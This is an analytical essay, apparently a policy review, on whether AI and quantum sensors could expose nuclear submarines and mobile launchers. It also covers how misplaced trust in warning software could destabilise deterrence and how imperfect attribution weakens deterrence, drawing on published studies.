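The attacker also has to hit every submarine and launcher at nearly the same time, because any it misses may fire. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, stresses this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). To destroy a country's mobile launchers, an attacker must track them all at once and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers may still move before the weapons arrive. Submarines are hard to track with small underwater drones, which have little power and communicate poorly through water. Even a network covering only the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would need advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

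The hiding side can respond. Ellison and colleagues describe the heavy losses that Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles inflicted on American bombers in Vietnam and on the Israeli air force in 1973. The United States answered with the F-117, the first true stealth aircraft, and in 1999 Yugoslav forces shot one down. Recognition software also gives hiders new opportunities to avoid detection. NATO researchers have noted cases of software mistaking tanks for cars or missing tents, and of basic camouflage fooling advanced infrared sensors.

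But countermeasures take time. The F-117 was used heavily in the Gulf War eight years before one was shot down, and a nuclear crisis could easily fall within such a gap. A state that is far behind may not catch up at all. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could change the logic of assured retaliation, and points out that a successful disarming strike could start and end a war within hours.

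Armed forces are often slow to adopt new technology. Robert Fulton tried to interest the British Admiralty in submarines about a century before Germany used them in the First World War. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Slow adoption may keep unreliable software away from launch decisions, but the Pentagon is pressing ahead with AI for intelligence work, which includes finding another country's launchers.

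Deterrence might also survive some loss of second-strike security. Jervis and others argued that secure arsenals had revolutionised international politics by making great-power war much less likely. Critics reply that nuclear states kept competing for military advantage as they had before. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of the critics' books, accepts that they cast considerable doubt on the theory, but finds support in them for the idea that fear of inadvertent escalation restrains nuclear rivals from fighting. This is Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". If this fear explains much of the nuclear peace, leaders who distrust their own software may become more careful for as long as that distrust lasts.

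### Horowitz on time and trust

Horowitz thinks the alarming and reassuring predictions could both be right at different times. He looks at particular uses of AI, such as recognising a missile launch, and compares how well the software works with how well its users think it works. This gap changes over three periods.

1. In the automation bias period, users think the software is better than it is and stop looking for its mistakes. In 2003, misplaced confidence in a system for telling friend from foe led Patriot missile crews to fire on friendly aircraft.
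2. In the trust gap period, users have lost faith, perhaps after an accident, while the software has gone on improving. Union generals in the American Civil War similarly preferred muzzle-loading rifles after better ones had matured. A warning officer might now ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.
3. In the calibrated period, experience has brought belief and performance together, and both kinds of mistake become less likely.

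Early, untested use of a technology is most dangerous if an armed force trusts the technology enough to rely on it. If commanders doubt it and keep it out of the warning centre, the immediate result is caution. Horowitz suggests that slightly too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it guards against automation bias.

The speed of progress matters for the same reason. The worst case is a middling pace, when software is impressive enough to deploy but not yet dependable. If AI improves slowly, armed forces will judge it unready and not deploy it. If it improves quickly, engineers may solve the reliability problems before they cause an accident. Forecasts are a poor guide to how fast AI will improve. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher expected AI to need about 45 years to be able to do mathematical research, but it was doing so within nine.

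He gives most weight to how confident a state is in its second strike. A government that trusts its submarines has little reason to risk automation, but one that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first minutes may accept software it knows to be unreliable. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system would fit this pattern. According to one of its designers, officials could switch it on in a crisis, and it would then check for signs of nuclear explosions and test its link to the General Staff. If the link had failed, it would transfer launch authority to officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

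Like Johnson, Horowitz thinks North Korea and Pakistan might feel this temptation, and he interprets Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons the same way. Autocrats have another motive, because a machine won't refuse an order or join a coup, though they may also dislike giving up control. Horowitz's argument therefore partly depends on the calculations about submarines. New sensors that made states doubt their second-strike capability would also make dangerous uses of AI more attractive.

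The life cycle is a conceptual model, and Horowitz says there is too little evidence even for a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. He also only partly addresses how hard it would be for users of a nuclear warning system to become calibrated. Users become calibrated by finding out when the software was right, but nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks to check a warning system against, so engineers would have to train it on simulated ones. AI developers also replace their models frequently, so officers who have learned one system's weaknesses may have to start again with the next.

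### Uses that might make a crisis safer

Software that recognised a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to check the warning and think. This would depend on procedure, since a military could instead use the extra minutes to launch its own missiles earlier.

AI can also look for faults in a state's own command network, and Scharre and Depp mention cybersecurity for nuclear command as one area where American work has continued. Repairing these faults makes retaliation more certain without helping the state disarm an adversary. But the same skills help an intruder search for faults in an adversary's network, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is repairing its own network or probing another's.

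Uncrewed aircraft and submarines might stay on patrol for months, which would help a country with few weapons keep some of them safe. But Horowitz expects most governments to reject nuclear-armed versions if they think they would lose control of them. In *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke*, Nelson (2025) argues more generally that some uses of new technology could strengthen defences or make states less afraid of one another's preparations. She thinks this is more likely if the technology spreads and arms control limits the qualities of weapons as well as their numbers.

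### What earlier assessments concluded

In *Disrupting Deterrence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues (2022) voted on which of 48 technologies mattered most to deterrence. The final eight included quantum information and sensing, decision-support systems, autonomous systems, cyber and electronic warfare, and hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre in flight. AI had no separate entry because several of the other technologies depend on it.

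None of the eight technologies appeared able to disable the American nuclear deterrent, although cyber and information attacks or hypersonic missiles might help in an attempt. Mazarr and colleagues concluded that a single technology is usually "an enabler, not a prime cause, of deterrence failure". They worried more about combinations of technologies that might persuade an aggressor it could paralyse its victim and win quickly. They thought this most plausible in a Chinese move against Taiwan or in the South China Sea.

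They also distinguished the effectiveness of a threat from the stability of the relationship, and found more general risks to stability. Automated systems on both sides might react to each other and turn a local clash into a global war. Quantum technology played a small part in their findings, mainly as a source of uncertainty about what a rival could do.

These conclusions are expert judgements, and the researchers thought that quantitative methods could not answer the question. They finished in September 2020, before the current generation of AI and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their reassurance about the American arsenal does not apply to a small one.

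Ellison and colleagues were more pessimistic overall in 2025, expecting new technologies to harm stability in the coming years. Yet their survey of 25 specialists supports the view that a technology's effect depends on how it is used. Only 24 percent rated AI's impact as high for a disarming first strike, compared with 66 percent for disrupting an opponent's targeting and analysis. The figure was 42 percent for delegating launch authority and 28 percent for concealing forces. With so few respondents, small differences mean little, but the gap between 24 and 66 percent is large.

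The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022) found that strategic, legal, moral and emotional factors might dominate many nuclear decisions, so technology may not matter most in a given crisis.

### Whether politics comes first

Caitlin Talmadge tested a similar idea against history in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). She examined three Cold War cases to see whether new weapons had caused escalation that states would otherwise have avoided, and mostly found that they had not. Technology was more often an intervening variable, meaning it helped turn a political or strategic choice into escalation.

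South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a commentary on her article, describes one of the cases. In 1954 NATO adopted MC 48, a strategy that relied on massive nuclear retaliation, although the technology to carry it out was still rudimentary. As the technology improved, policymakers became more cautious about escalation. If weapons had determined the strategy, one would expect the threats to have grown as the technology improved.

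The commentary applies her argument to India and Pakistan, with mixed success. In 2019 India bombed targets inside Pakistan without French Rafale fighters, though its prime minister later said he had missed having them. This suggests that resolve mattered more than equipment. The commentary also argues that Pakistan's new nuclear weapons did not prompt its 1999 operation at Kargil, in Kashmir, because the operation followed an older plan. This inference is weaker, since one would also expect a government emboldened by nuclear weapons to carry out an old plan only after testing them.

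Talmadge accepts that technology can contribute to inadvertent escalation, particularly when it makes striking first look advantageous. According to South Asian Voices, this danger may be greater in South Asia, where the rivals are neighbours, distrust each other deeply and are unequal in power. Talmadge's argument is also less reassuring than it may seem. If a technology is necessary for some kinds of escalation, removing it would prevent them even if the motive was political. Her cases also come from a period in which no crisis became a nuclear war, so they cannot show what would have turned a crisis into one.

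### Where the three views part

Pessimists, believers in robust deterrence and those who think it depends on the use disagree about five questions.

- Can an attacker find hidden nuclear forces? Pessimists expect AI and new sensors to expose mobile launchers and perhaps submarines. Believers in robustness answer that finding most of them is not enough. Horowitz thinks it depends on batteries, communications and the speed of the attacker's weapons as well as on AI.
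- Can a victim name its attacker? Pessimists fear that intruders will stay anonymous. The dispute is mostly about cyber operations and other attacks that do not involve missiles.
- Can leaders trust their command networks? A single intrusion might silence all ten submarines at once, which the arithmetic of independent losses ignores. AI could help either the intruder or the defender to find the fault first.
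- Do people and AI models escalate when AI informs or makes the decisions? Pessimists expect haste and misplaced trust. Horowitz expects training and experience to change how people use the advice, while Talmadge's argument implies that leaders' aims will usually matter more.
- Do misperceptions outrun the technology? Ellison and colleagues report that senior American officials, speaking in private meetings, could not name a specific Chinese military AI programme behind their fears about stability. If governments act on such fears, a crisis could turn into war even though both sides' submarines were safe.

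## Whether new sensors can find hidden nuclear forces

Physics can settle much of the argument about whether an attacker could find another state's nuclear forces. States hide missiles mainly on submarines and on trucks, and a sensor that exposed one might be useless against the other because they rely on different cover. Seawater stops radar and most light, so almost none of the instruments that work on land can detect a submarine a few hundred metres down. Missile trucks stay hidden by moving, using tunnels and camouflage, and blending in with other trucks on the road.

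### From detection to destruction

An attacker must first detect a submarine by picking its signal out of the background noise. The attacker must then identify it as a ballistic missile submarine rather than a whale, a decoy or an attack submarine, which hunts other vessels. The attacker must track the submarine until a weapon arrives, and the weapon must destroy it. A disarming strike needs all four steps to work against every submarine at nearly the same moment, since the first explosion may warn the rest. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, an attacker would destroy a given submarine only about 66 percent of the time.

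Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why even the first step is hard. Software that searches a large stretch of ocean must classify faint signals as submarines or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If it classifies a million signals an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 10,000 times, it will produce a hundred false alarms an hour in waters that may hold two or three submarines. The navy can make the software stricter, but then it will miss real submarines whose signals are weak.

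Movement adds a further problem. A ship can search for a wreck by sweeping the sea in strips, and it will have found the wreck by the end. A submarine can wander into a strip that the searcher has already covered. If one complete sweep takes a time T, a simple model of random search puts the chance of having found the submarine after a time t at

1 − e^(−t/T).

The chance of finding the submarine is 63 percent after one sweep, 95 percent after three and 99 percent after about four and a half, but it never reaches 100 percent. These figures assume that the submarine isn't trying to get away.

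Contacts also go out of date. Six hours after a sensor last detected it, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 9,700 square kilometres, or about 155,000 at 20 knots. Tracking software tries to join successive contacts into a path, but it can also join false alarms into the path of a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick reports that tracking breaks down above a certain density of false alarms, however much computing power is available. Better AI can't overcome this limit unless it reduces the false alarms.

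The US Navy once tracked much of the Soviet missile submarine force. Its attack submarines were quieter than the Soviet missile submarines and could follow them from port, so it did not have to search for them at sea. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Noisy submarines, at least, are therefore not naturally invulnerable.

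Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage. An American general told Congress in 2021 that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. Russia's newest missile submarines are probably only slightly louder. The evidence on China is more mixed. American naval intelligence rated Chinese missile submarines fairly noisy in 2009, but a retired intelligence officer testified in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding them when a crisis began.

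### Listening for a submarine

Sound travels well through water, so navies have always relied on it most to find submarines. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the searcher's position. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects its echo. It can find a silent submarine, but the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to leave.

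Passive sonar could once detect submarines hundreds of kilometres away. That range has shrunk as builders have mounted machinery on sound-absorbing supports, covered hulls with rubber tiles and redesigned propellers. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as the British *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant* did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Stefanick reproduces a Chinese navy study of American listening equipment in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. The study estimated that a long seabed microphone array could detect a fast Chinese submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres, but a slow one, as a missile submarine on patrol would probably be, at only 5 to 63 kilometres. An array towed behind a ship could detect the slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres.

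Detecting submarines by sound depends as much on the ocean as on the equipment. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and in shallow water a small change of direction can greatly weaken a sound. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming will alter how sound travels underwater, and therefore how well submarines can hide. Navies that have mapped the acoustics of their patrol areas will have to keep updating those maps.

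AI could help with passive sonar because the task is to recognise patterns in sound. A program trained on recordings can learn to pick out the faint hum of a particular pump where a human operator would hear only shipping. But it needs recordings of the submarines it is meant to find, and there are few of a new class that rarely leaves protected waters. It also cannot recover a sound that the ocean has scattered beyond recognition. Stefanick doubts that better processing can make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas.

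### The magnetism of a steel hull

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have used this distortion to hunt submarines since the Second World War. Quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms, electrons or superconducting circuits, and they are the main reason people expect quantum technology to expose submarines.

From far enough away, a hull behaves like a bar magnet, whose field weakens with the cube of distance. At twice the distance it is one-eighth as strong. If B is the weakest field a sensor can detect, m is the hull's magnetic strength and μ₀ is a physical constant, the greatest distance at which the sensor could notice the hull is roughly

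d = (μ₀m / 2πB)^(1/3).

A quantum magnetometer's range grows only with the cube root of its sensitivity. A sensor ten times as sensitive reaches 2.15 times as far, and one a thousand times as sensitive reaches ten times as far. A tenfold increase in range still matters because it covers a hundred times the area of sea, but each extra kilometre takes a lot of engineering work.

Liam Coy's MIT bachelor's thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2025), models the new American Columbia-class submarine as a steel ellipsoid 171 metres long and calculates the magnetism that the Earth's field would induce in it. Hospitals already use superconducting sensors to measure the brain's magnetic field, which is about 100 femtotesla, or roughly two billionths of the strength of the Earth's. The calculation suggests that such a sensor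 could detect the submarine from about 10 kilometres away, compared with the 1.2 kilometres that the manufacturer claims for the detector on American naval helicopters.

That estimate assumes that the sensor's own noise is the only limit. At sea, the natural magnetic field also fluctuates by 1 to 100 nanotesla, while a submarine a kilometre away adds 0.2 to 2. Coy cites an experiment with an airborne superconducting sensor in which random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla remained after processing, a hundred times the field that the 10-kilometre estimate assumes the sensor can detect. Using 0.01 nanotesla in the formula cuts the range to under 3 kilometres. A sensor a thousand times more sensitive would not extend that range, because it would measure the same fluctuations more precisely.

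Lindsay Rand's doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not* (2023), compared sensors that use different quantum effects. Rand assumed that a submarine's owner had suppressed 99 percent of its magnetic signature. This figure is a guess, since no navy publishes the real one, but it shortens the detection range by a factor of only about 4.6, because range varies with the cube root of the signature. She also required a signal ten times the sensor's limit, to reduce false alarms.

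| Sensor | Weakest field in the laboratory (picotesla) | Estimated range | Main difficulty at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-cooled atoms | 100 | 40 m | Early stage; needs extreme cooling |
| Helium gas, already in service | 1 | 200 m | Depends on its angle to the Earth's field |
| Diamond with deliberate flaws | 1 | 200 m | Needs better-made diamonds |
| Superconducting loop | 0.001 | 1,800 m | Needs extreme cold; less sensitive when moving |
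| Heated atomic vapour | 0.0001 | 3,800 m | Works only in a narrow range of fields |

The newest sensor designs are not the best. The superconducting loop is decades old, and the diamond sensor only matches the helium detector now in service, which is itself a quantum device. The heated-vapour sensor has the longest range, but Coy notes that it needs magnetic shielding, which is a problem for an instrument that has to measure the magnetic field in the open sea.

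Rand then considered what it would take to watch the whole ocean. With an optimistic range of 10 kilometres, each sensor covers about 314 square kilometres, so covering 300 million square kilometres of sea would take about a million floating buoys. A range of 1 kilometre would require nearly 100 million. The buoys would need maintenance through storms and sabotage, and any rival would notice them. Following each submarine from port is more practical, but it would need fast drones with far better batteries, or a large fleet of attack submarines. If the trackers lost a submarine, they might not find it again.

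Ocean-wide detection is the easiest case to refute. Magnetometers pose a greater threat to a country whose submarines must use a narrow exit than the estimate of a million buoys suggests. A line of sensors across the Miyako Strait would need only about 13 with a range of 10 kilometres, or 125 with a range of 1 kilometre. It would reveal only that something had passed, so another system would have to track it from there. Rand acknowledges that a network is more feasible if the attacker needs to know where the submarines are only for a short time, and a planned first strike would meet that condition.

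In April 2025 the website NextGen Defense reported that China had developed a drone-mounted magnetic detector for hunting submarines. Coy cites the report as an example of coverage that adds to alarm. Drones are a cheap way to carry magnetometers low over the water, and many drones could search more sea than a few helicopters. But each would still have to pass close to the submarine, because the magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance whatever carries the sensor. The detection range against a real submarine, at a stated depth and in ordinary sea conditions, would be a better measure of the threat than the instrument's sensitivity.

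Navies can also make submarines less magnetic. They already run currents around a hull in port to remove the magnetism it has built up, though the effect fades over several months. They could do this more often, fit coils that cancel the remaining field, or build hulls from titanium, as the Soviet Union sometimes did. A captain can also reduce the signal by steering across the Earth's field rather than along it. Decoys that imitate a hull's magnetism would be more effective against a sensitive detector, because it would pick them up from farther away.

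### Gravity, wakes and light

A quantum gravimeter measures tiny differences in gravity from how atoms fall. In principle, it could find a submarine that had masked all its other signals, because a navy can demagnetise a submarine but can't do much about its mass. One theoretical design that Rand describes would detect a submarine from about 200 metres. The US Navy says its submarines can dive to about 240 metres, so one at full depth could pass out of range beneath a gravimeter on the surface. The instruments also take longer to produce a reading than magnetometers do, which is a serious weakness against a moving target. And they would have to distinguish a submarine's gravity from that of the seabed, which in the Taiwan Strait has sand waves more than 15 metres high.

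Satellites might find a submarine by its effects on the sea surface. A moving hull raises a slight hump of water above it and leaves a wake. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from many radar echoes, can sometimes detect these patterns through cloud and at night. American and Soviet scientists studied this method from the 1970s onwards. Recent Chinese simulations support the published American finding that detection becomes much less likely when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. Missile submarines usually patrol slowly and at depth, so a captain can defeat the method without new equipment. Quantum versions of this radar might pick out fainter signals, but Rand found the technology too immature to estimate how much it would help.

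Lidar, which fires laser pulses and times the reflections, comes closest to making the sea transparent in the ordinary sense. Chinese scientists planning an ocean-research satellite used the phrase "transparent ocean", and some Western analysts took it as a warning. Stefanick estimates that a satellite in low orbit, which covers about 7,000 metres a second, would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to put three on a submarine hull 10 metres wide. At one joule a pulse, that requires a two-kilowatt laser, which is large but perhaps not impossible, since laser weapons start at around ten kilowatts. Clouds are a greater obstacle. They cover the Taiwan Strait between half and four-fifths of the time, and a tracker would have to start again each time it lost its target under them. Any other object about 10 metres across would also look like a submarine.

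An attacker might try to avoid searching by fixing a beacon to a submarine's hull in port. But the submarine's owner could also notice a beacon loud or bright enough for the attacker to follow, and can inspect the hull with underwater robots before each patrol.

### Who gains from better sensors

Stefanick's main argument is that better sensors may protect submarines more than they threaten them. This applies especially to China and Russia, which keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, known as bastions. A Chinese sensor near the Chinese coast can draw power from a cable, does not need to be quiet, and has aircraft overhead to follow up a contact, whereas an American drone in the same waters has to stay silent and carry its own energy across an ocean.

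An American submarine looking for a Chinese missile submarine in a bastion is also moving among Chinese sensors, and either side may detect the other first. If the sensors are three times as likely on any given day to detect the intruder as the intruder is to find its target, they will detect it first three times in four. Even if the intruder finds the missile submarine first and starts to follow it, the missile submarine's captain can lead it over a field of seabed sensors. The CIA called this tactic "delousing" during the Cold War.

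Russia is also developing Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle that its designers say can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres. An attacker relying only on sound would have to investigate each decoy, which would take time and increase the attacker's risk of being discovered. How well Surrogat works is not publicly known.

Bastions tie up ships and attack submarines that China or Russia may want elsewhere, and they put missile submarines where a conventional war is likely to be fought. An American commander hunting Chinese attack submarines to protect a convoy could accidentally sink or endanger a missile submarine. Chinese leaders might then conclude that the United States had begun to disarm them. This kind of inadvertent escalation could happen without new technology, but the sensors that protect a bastion might increase the risk by showing China every American submarine that enters.

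The United States, by contrast, scatters its missile submarines over tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Evidence that nobody can track the whole American fleet does little to show whether somebody could follow a single British submarine from its only base.

### How far the forecasts differ

The broadest recent assessment is *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez 2026), an article in *International Security* by Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at MIT. It covers the technologies that appear most often in warnings that submarines could become easier to find: quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space, advanced acoustic sensors and lidar. For each, Sanchez identified what limits detection now, then estimated, to the nearest factor of ten, whether the technology could overcome that limit.

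An earlier abstract of the study, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a ballistic missile submarine), gives Sanchez's reasons for rejecting most of them. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the factors that limit detection. A quantum magnetometer, for example, is more sensitive, but the obstacle is natural noise. Space-based sensors and lidar address real limits but would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. Only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and the results in the open literature point to gradual gains. Sanchez concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

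Estimates to the nearest factor of ten suit this question well, because if a technology falls short by a factor of a thousand, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 500 or 2,000. They are less useful for AI and sonar, where the gains are modest and a doubling of range might matter in a strait or outside a port. Sanchez could assess only unclassified research, and a navy that had made a breakthrough would have strong reason to keep it secret. According to a summary of the article from Harvard's Belfer Center, which edits the journal, the technologies pose no meaningful near-term threat to forces that are survivable today. The conclusion is limited to those forces, so it doesn't cover noisy submarines.

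Other writers are much more worried. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. It predicts that AI will move from assisting the search to directing it, so that navies could predict where submarines will be. *The Impact of Quantum Sensing on Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a review of published research, concludes that quantum sensing may make nuclear forces much harder to hide, encourage pre-emptive strikes and make retaliation less credible. It predicts that only a few countries will have the technology at first, which would leave their rivals exposed.

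The review's account of the physics is closer to the sceptics' view than its conclusion suggests. It puts the reach of today's magnetometers at a few hundred metres and rates submarine detection with superconducting sensors at level 4 on a nine-level readiness scale, meaning that it works in a laboratory. It suggests that future sensors might detect submarines at several hundred metres, or perhaps kilometres. Coy and Rand already allow for such ranges and still think that submarines will survive. The main disagreement is over whether detection at those ranges would threaten a second strike. The review treats natural noise as one engineering problem among several and goes from better detection to the loss of a second strike without working out how many sensors an attacker would need or how it would follow a submarine after finding it.

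Timing accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. The review says that practical use is years away but gives no date. Rand looked ten years ahead, Stefanick twenty, and Sanchez speaks of decades. A forecast for the 2030s contradicts all three, and the weather comparison doesn't support it, because meteorologists have thousands of stations that report openly and the weather doesn't change in response to forecasts.

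The sceptics have the stronger case, but they agree partly because they share material. Coy, for instance, takes the figure of a million buoys and much of the comparison of sensors from Rand. Coy also identifies a reason their conclusion could be too confident. If noise limits magnetic detection, software that removes noise could extend the range where better sensors can't. A program that cut the remaining fluctuations tenfold would more than double the range, from under 3 kilometres to nearly 6. That would still be too short to search the Pacific, but it would make AI useful for magnetic detection as well as sonar.

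### Missiles on land

The arguments about submarines depend on seawater weakening or scattering signals. They don't apply to missiles carried on trucks, because satellite radar only has to pass through air and cloud to reach them.

In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that states could no longer rely on hardening and concealment. More accurate weapons had made concrete silos less protective, and better remote sensing had made mobile forces easier to find. *The Impact of Quantum Sensing on Nuclear Deterrence* summarises their case as a claim that disarming strikes were becoming more feasible. Advances in AI image analysis have since strengthened their argument about finding vehicles.

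Silos are easy to find, because satellites can photograph their construction, but they are hard to destroy. Planners usually assume they need two warheads per silo, so an attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each would use up its arsenal faster than it destroyed the other side's. Quantum navigation might improve accuracy, but Rand expects the gain to be gradual. Present long-range missiles release their warheads before re-entry, and the warheads then fall without steering, so a better instrument on the missile can't correct errors that arise after release. Estimates Rand cites suggest that a conventional warhead would have to land within about 10 metres of a hardened silo to destroy it, or about 20 metres of a mobile launcher.

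Time is the main difficulty in targeting mobile launchers. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, a satellite passes once an hour, and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. In the worst case, the launcher has 90 minutes to move and could travel 60 kilometres by road. If satellites pass every five minutes, this distance falls to about 23 kilometres. Even under constant observation, the launcher could drive 20 kilometres while the missile is in the air. Beyond a certain point, more satellites therefore help less than faster weapons or weapons that can be redirected in flight, a difficulty that Horowitz also stresses.

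But mobile launchers don't move all day. Crews have to stop to rest and refuel, and a parked launcher is as easy to hit as any other truck once somebody has found it. If a country has few roads strong enough for heavy launchers, or few shelters to put them in, a searcher has fewer places to watch. Constant movement also wears out vehicles and crews, and the other side may see it as preparation for an attack.

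AI could matter most in image analysis. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and a million other large vehicles. Software that mistakes one vehicle in a thousand for a launcher would produce a thousand false targets, far too many to attack. An error rate of one in 100,000 would produce only ten, and an attacker could consider striking those along with the 50 real launchers. Making the software a hundred times more accurate therefore cuts the false targets a hundredfold, whereas making a magnetometer a hundred times more sensitive would extend its range less than fivefold. This is the best reason to think that AI threatens mobile missiles more than it threatens submarines.

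The example assumes that mistakes are accidental, but the defender will try to cause them. If 200 convincing dummies accompanied the 50 launchers, the attacker would have 250 targets even if it recognised everything else perfectly. To be convincing, a dummy may have to match a launcher's heat, radar reflection and tyre tracks as well as its shape, and it has to move with the same kinds of escort. An attacker who combines several sensors can look for any feature the builders got wrong. Dummies are still likely to cost much less than the missiles an attacker would fire at them.

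Some countries keep missiles underground, including China, which has built mountain tunnels where it can move them out of sight of satellites. Quantum gravimeters have a better chance of finding tunnels than submarines, because a tunnel is a large hole that stays in one place. The review reports that an experimental gravimeter outperformed commercial instruments at finding tunnels by a factor of 1.5 to 4. But it rates quantum gravimeters at level 4 only for measurements from a fixed position, and says that using them on aircraft or satellites is beyond present technology. An attacker would therefore have to carry the instrument onto the mountain. Finding a tunnel would also not reveal where in it the missiles were, though an attacker might settle for blocking the exits.

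The defender can also attack the sensors. Chinese researchers have published methods for sending false echoes to radar satellites so that nonexistent objects appear in the images. Stefanick discusses these methods as protection for submarines, but they could also be used to create false launchers. The defender would need to know precisely where the satellite is, and an attacker with several satellites could compare their images to look for false objects. Jamming the radar with noise is simpler, but it reveals that the area is worth hiding, so the defender would have to jam many empty areas as well.

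## Whether a state can deter attackers it cannot identify with certainty

Concealment and decoys can preserve the means to retaliate, but a victim also has to know whom to retaliate against. A network intrusion or a raid by soldiers without insignia may leave the attacker's identity in doubt, which reduces the punishment an attacker expects. The earlier calculation of this effect treated the chance of identification as fixed, but *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that it also depends on how the other suspects behave.

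### Several suspects and one noisy signal

Their model has one defender and several possible attackers.

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike. It attacks if its gain, which only it knows, exceeds the extra punishment it risks by attacking.
2. The defender receives a signal, meaning all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who was responsible. The signal may be wrong.
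3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It benefits from punishing the guilty and pays a price for punishing the innocent.

If a defender loses 1 by hitting an innocent party and gains y by retaliating, retaliation makes sense only when the suspect's probability of guilt is above 1 − y. When y is 0.4, the defender must be more than 60 percent sure of the suspect's guilt.

The signal can mislead in three ways. In a false alarm, the defender sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to run a test. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers for the damage the Stuxnet worm was doing to its centrifuges. In a misidentification, the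 defender blames the wrong actor. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US Department of Defense networks. The department blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate.

Suppose there are two possible attackers. A attacks with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.1, and they never attack together. The defender notices every attack and has no false alarms, but its signal names the right attacker only 80 percent of the time. If the signal names B, the probability that B is guilty is

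(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.12, or about 0.67.

A defender who needs to be 60 percent sure will retaliate against B. If A becomes more aggressive and attacks with probability 0.4, more of A's attacks will look like B's, and the probability that B is guilty will fall to 0.08 / 0.16, or 0.5. The defender then does not retaliate, even though neither B's behavior nor the skill of the defender's investigators has changed.

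B can take advantage of this. When the defender acted on signals naming B, it punished B for 80 percent of its attacks, so B attacked only if its gain exceeded 80 percent of the harm retaliation would do to it. Now that the defender no longer acts on those signals, any gain is enough. B will attack more often, but that also makes it more suspect, and once its attack rate reaches 0.15, a signal naming it is again right 60 percent of the time. A's aggression has therefore let B increase its attacks by half.

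The process stops there because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others. If A and B both doubled their attacks, each would be as suspect as before. The model therefore has a single equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change, and attacks don't keep increasing.

Some attackers deliberately exploit another state's reputation. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a natural suspect after its attack on Sony Pictures. An extension of the model predicts that imitators will prefer to pose as states that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such states is more convincing.

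A government that can't be certain who attacked it can't deter its rivals one at a time. If it concentrates on China and Russia and ignores everyone else, the others will attack more, which will make Chinese and Russian attacks harder to identify.

The example makes this look more precise than it can be in practice. No government knows that a rival will attack its power grid with probability 0.2, and there is hardly any record of the gravest attacks from which to estimate a rate. The model also assumes that punishing a known attacker is worthwhile, and between nuclear powers that is often a harder problem than identifying the attacker.

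### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence, and in the model, reducing false alarms always does. If, in the original example, the defender also gets a false signal naming B in one of every 20 cases where nobody attacks, a signal naming B is right only 52 percent of the time, down from 67 percent. The defender then does not retaliate against B, although A is no more aggressive. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can correctly identify the newly detected attackers, or if it detects more attacks of every kind without getting worse at telling the attackers apart.

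A defender is sometimes better off missing an attack than misidentifying the attacker. When A attacks with probability 0.4, a fifth of its attacks look like B's. A goes unpunished for those attacks, and they make the defender less sure that B is responsible when a signal points to B. If the defender never noticed them, A would escape punishment just as often, but a signal pointing to B would always be correct.

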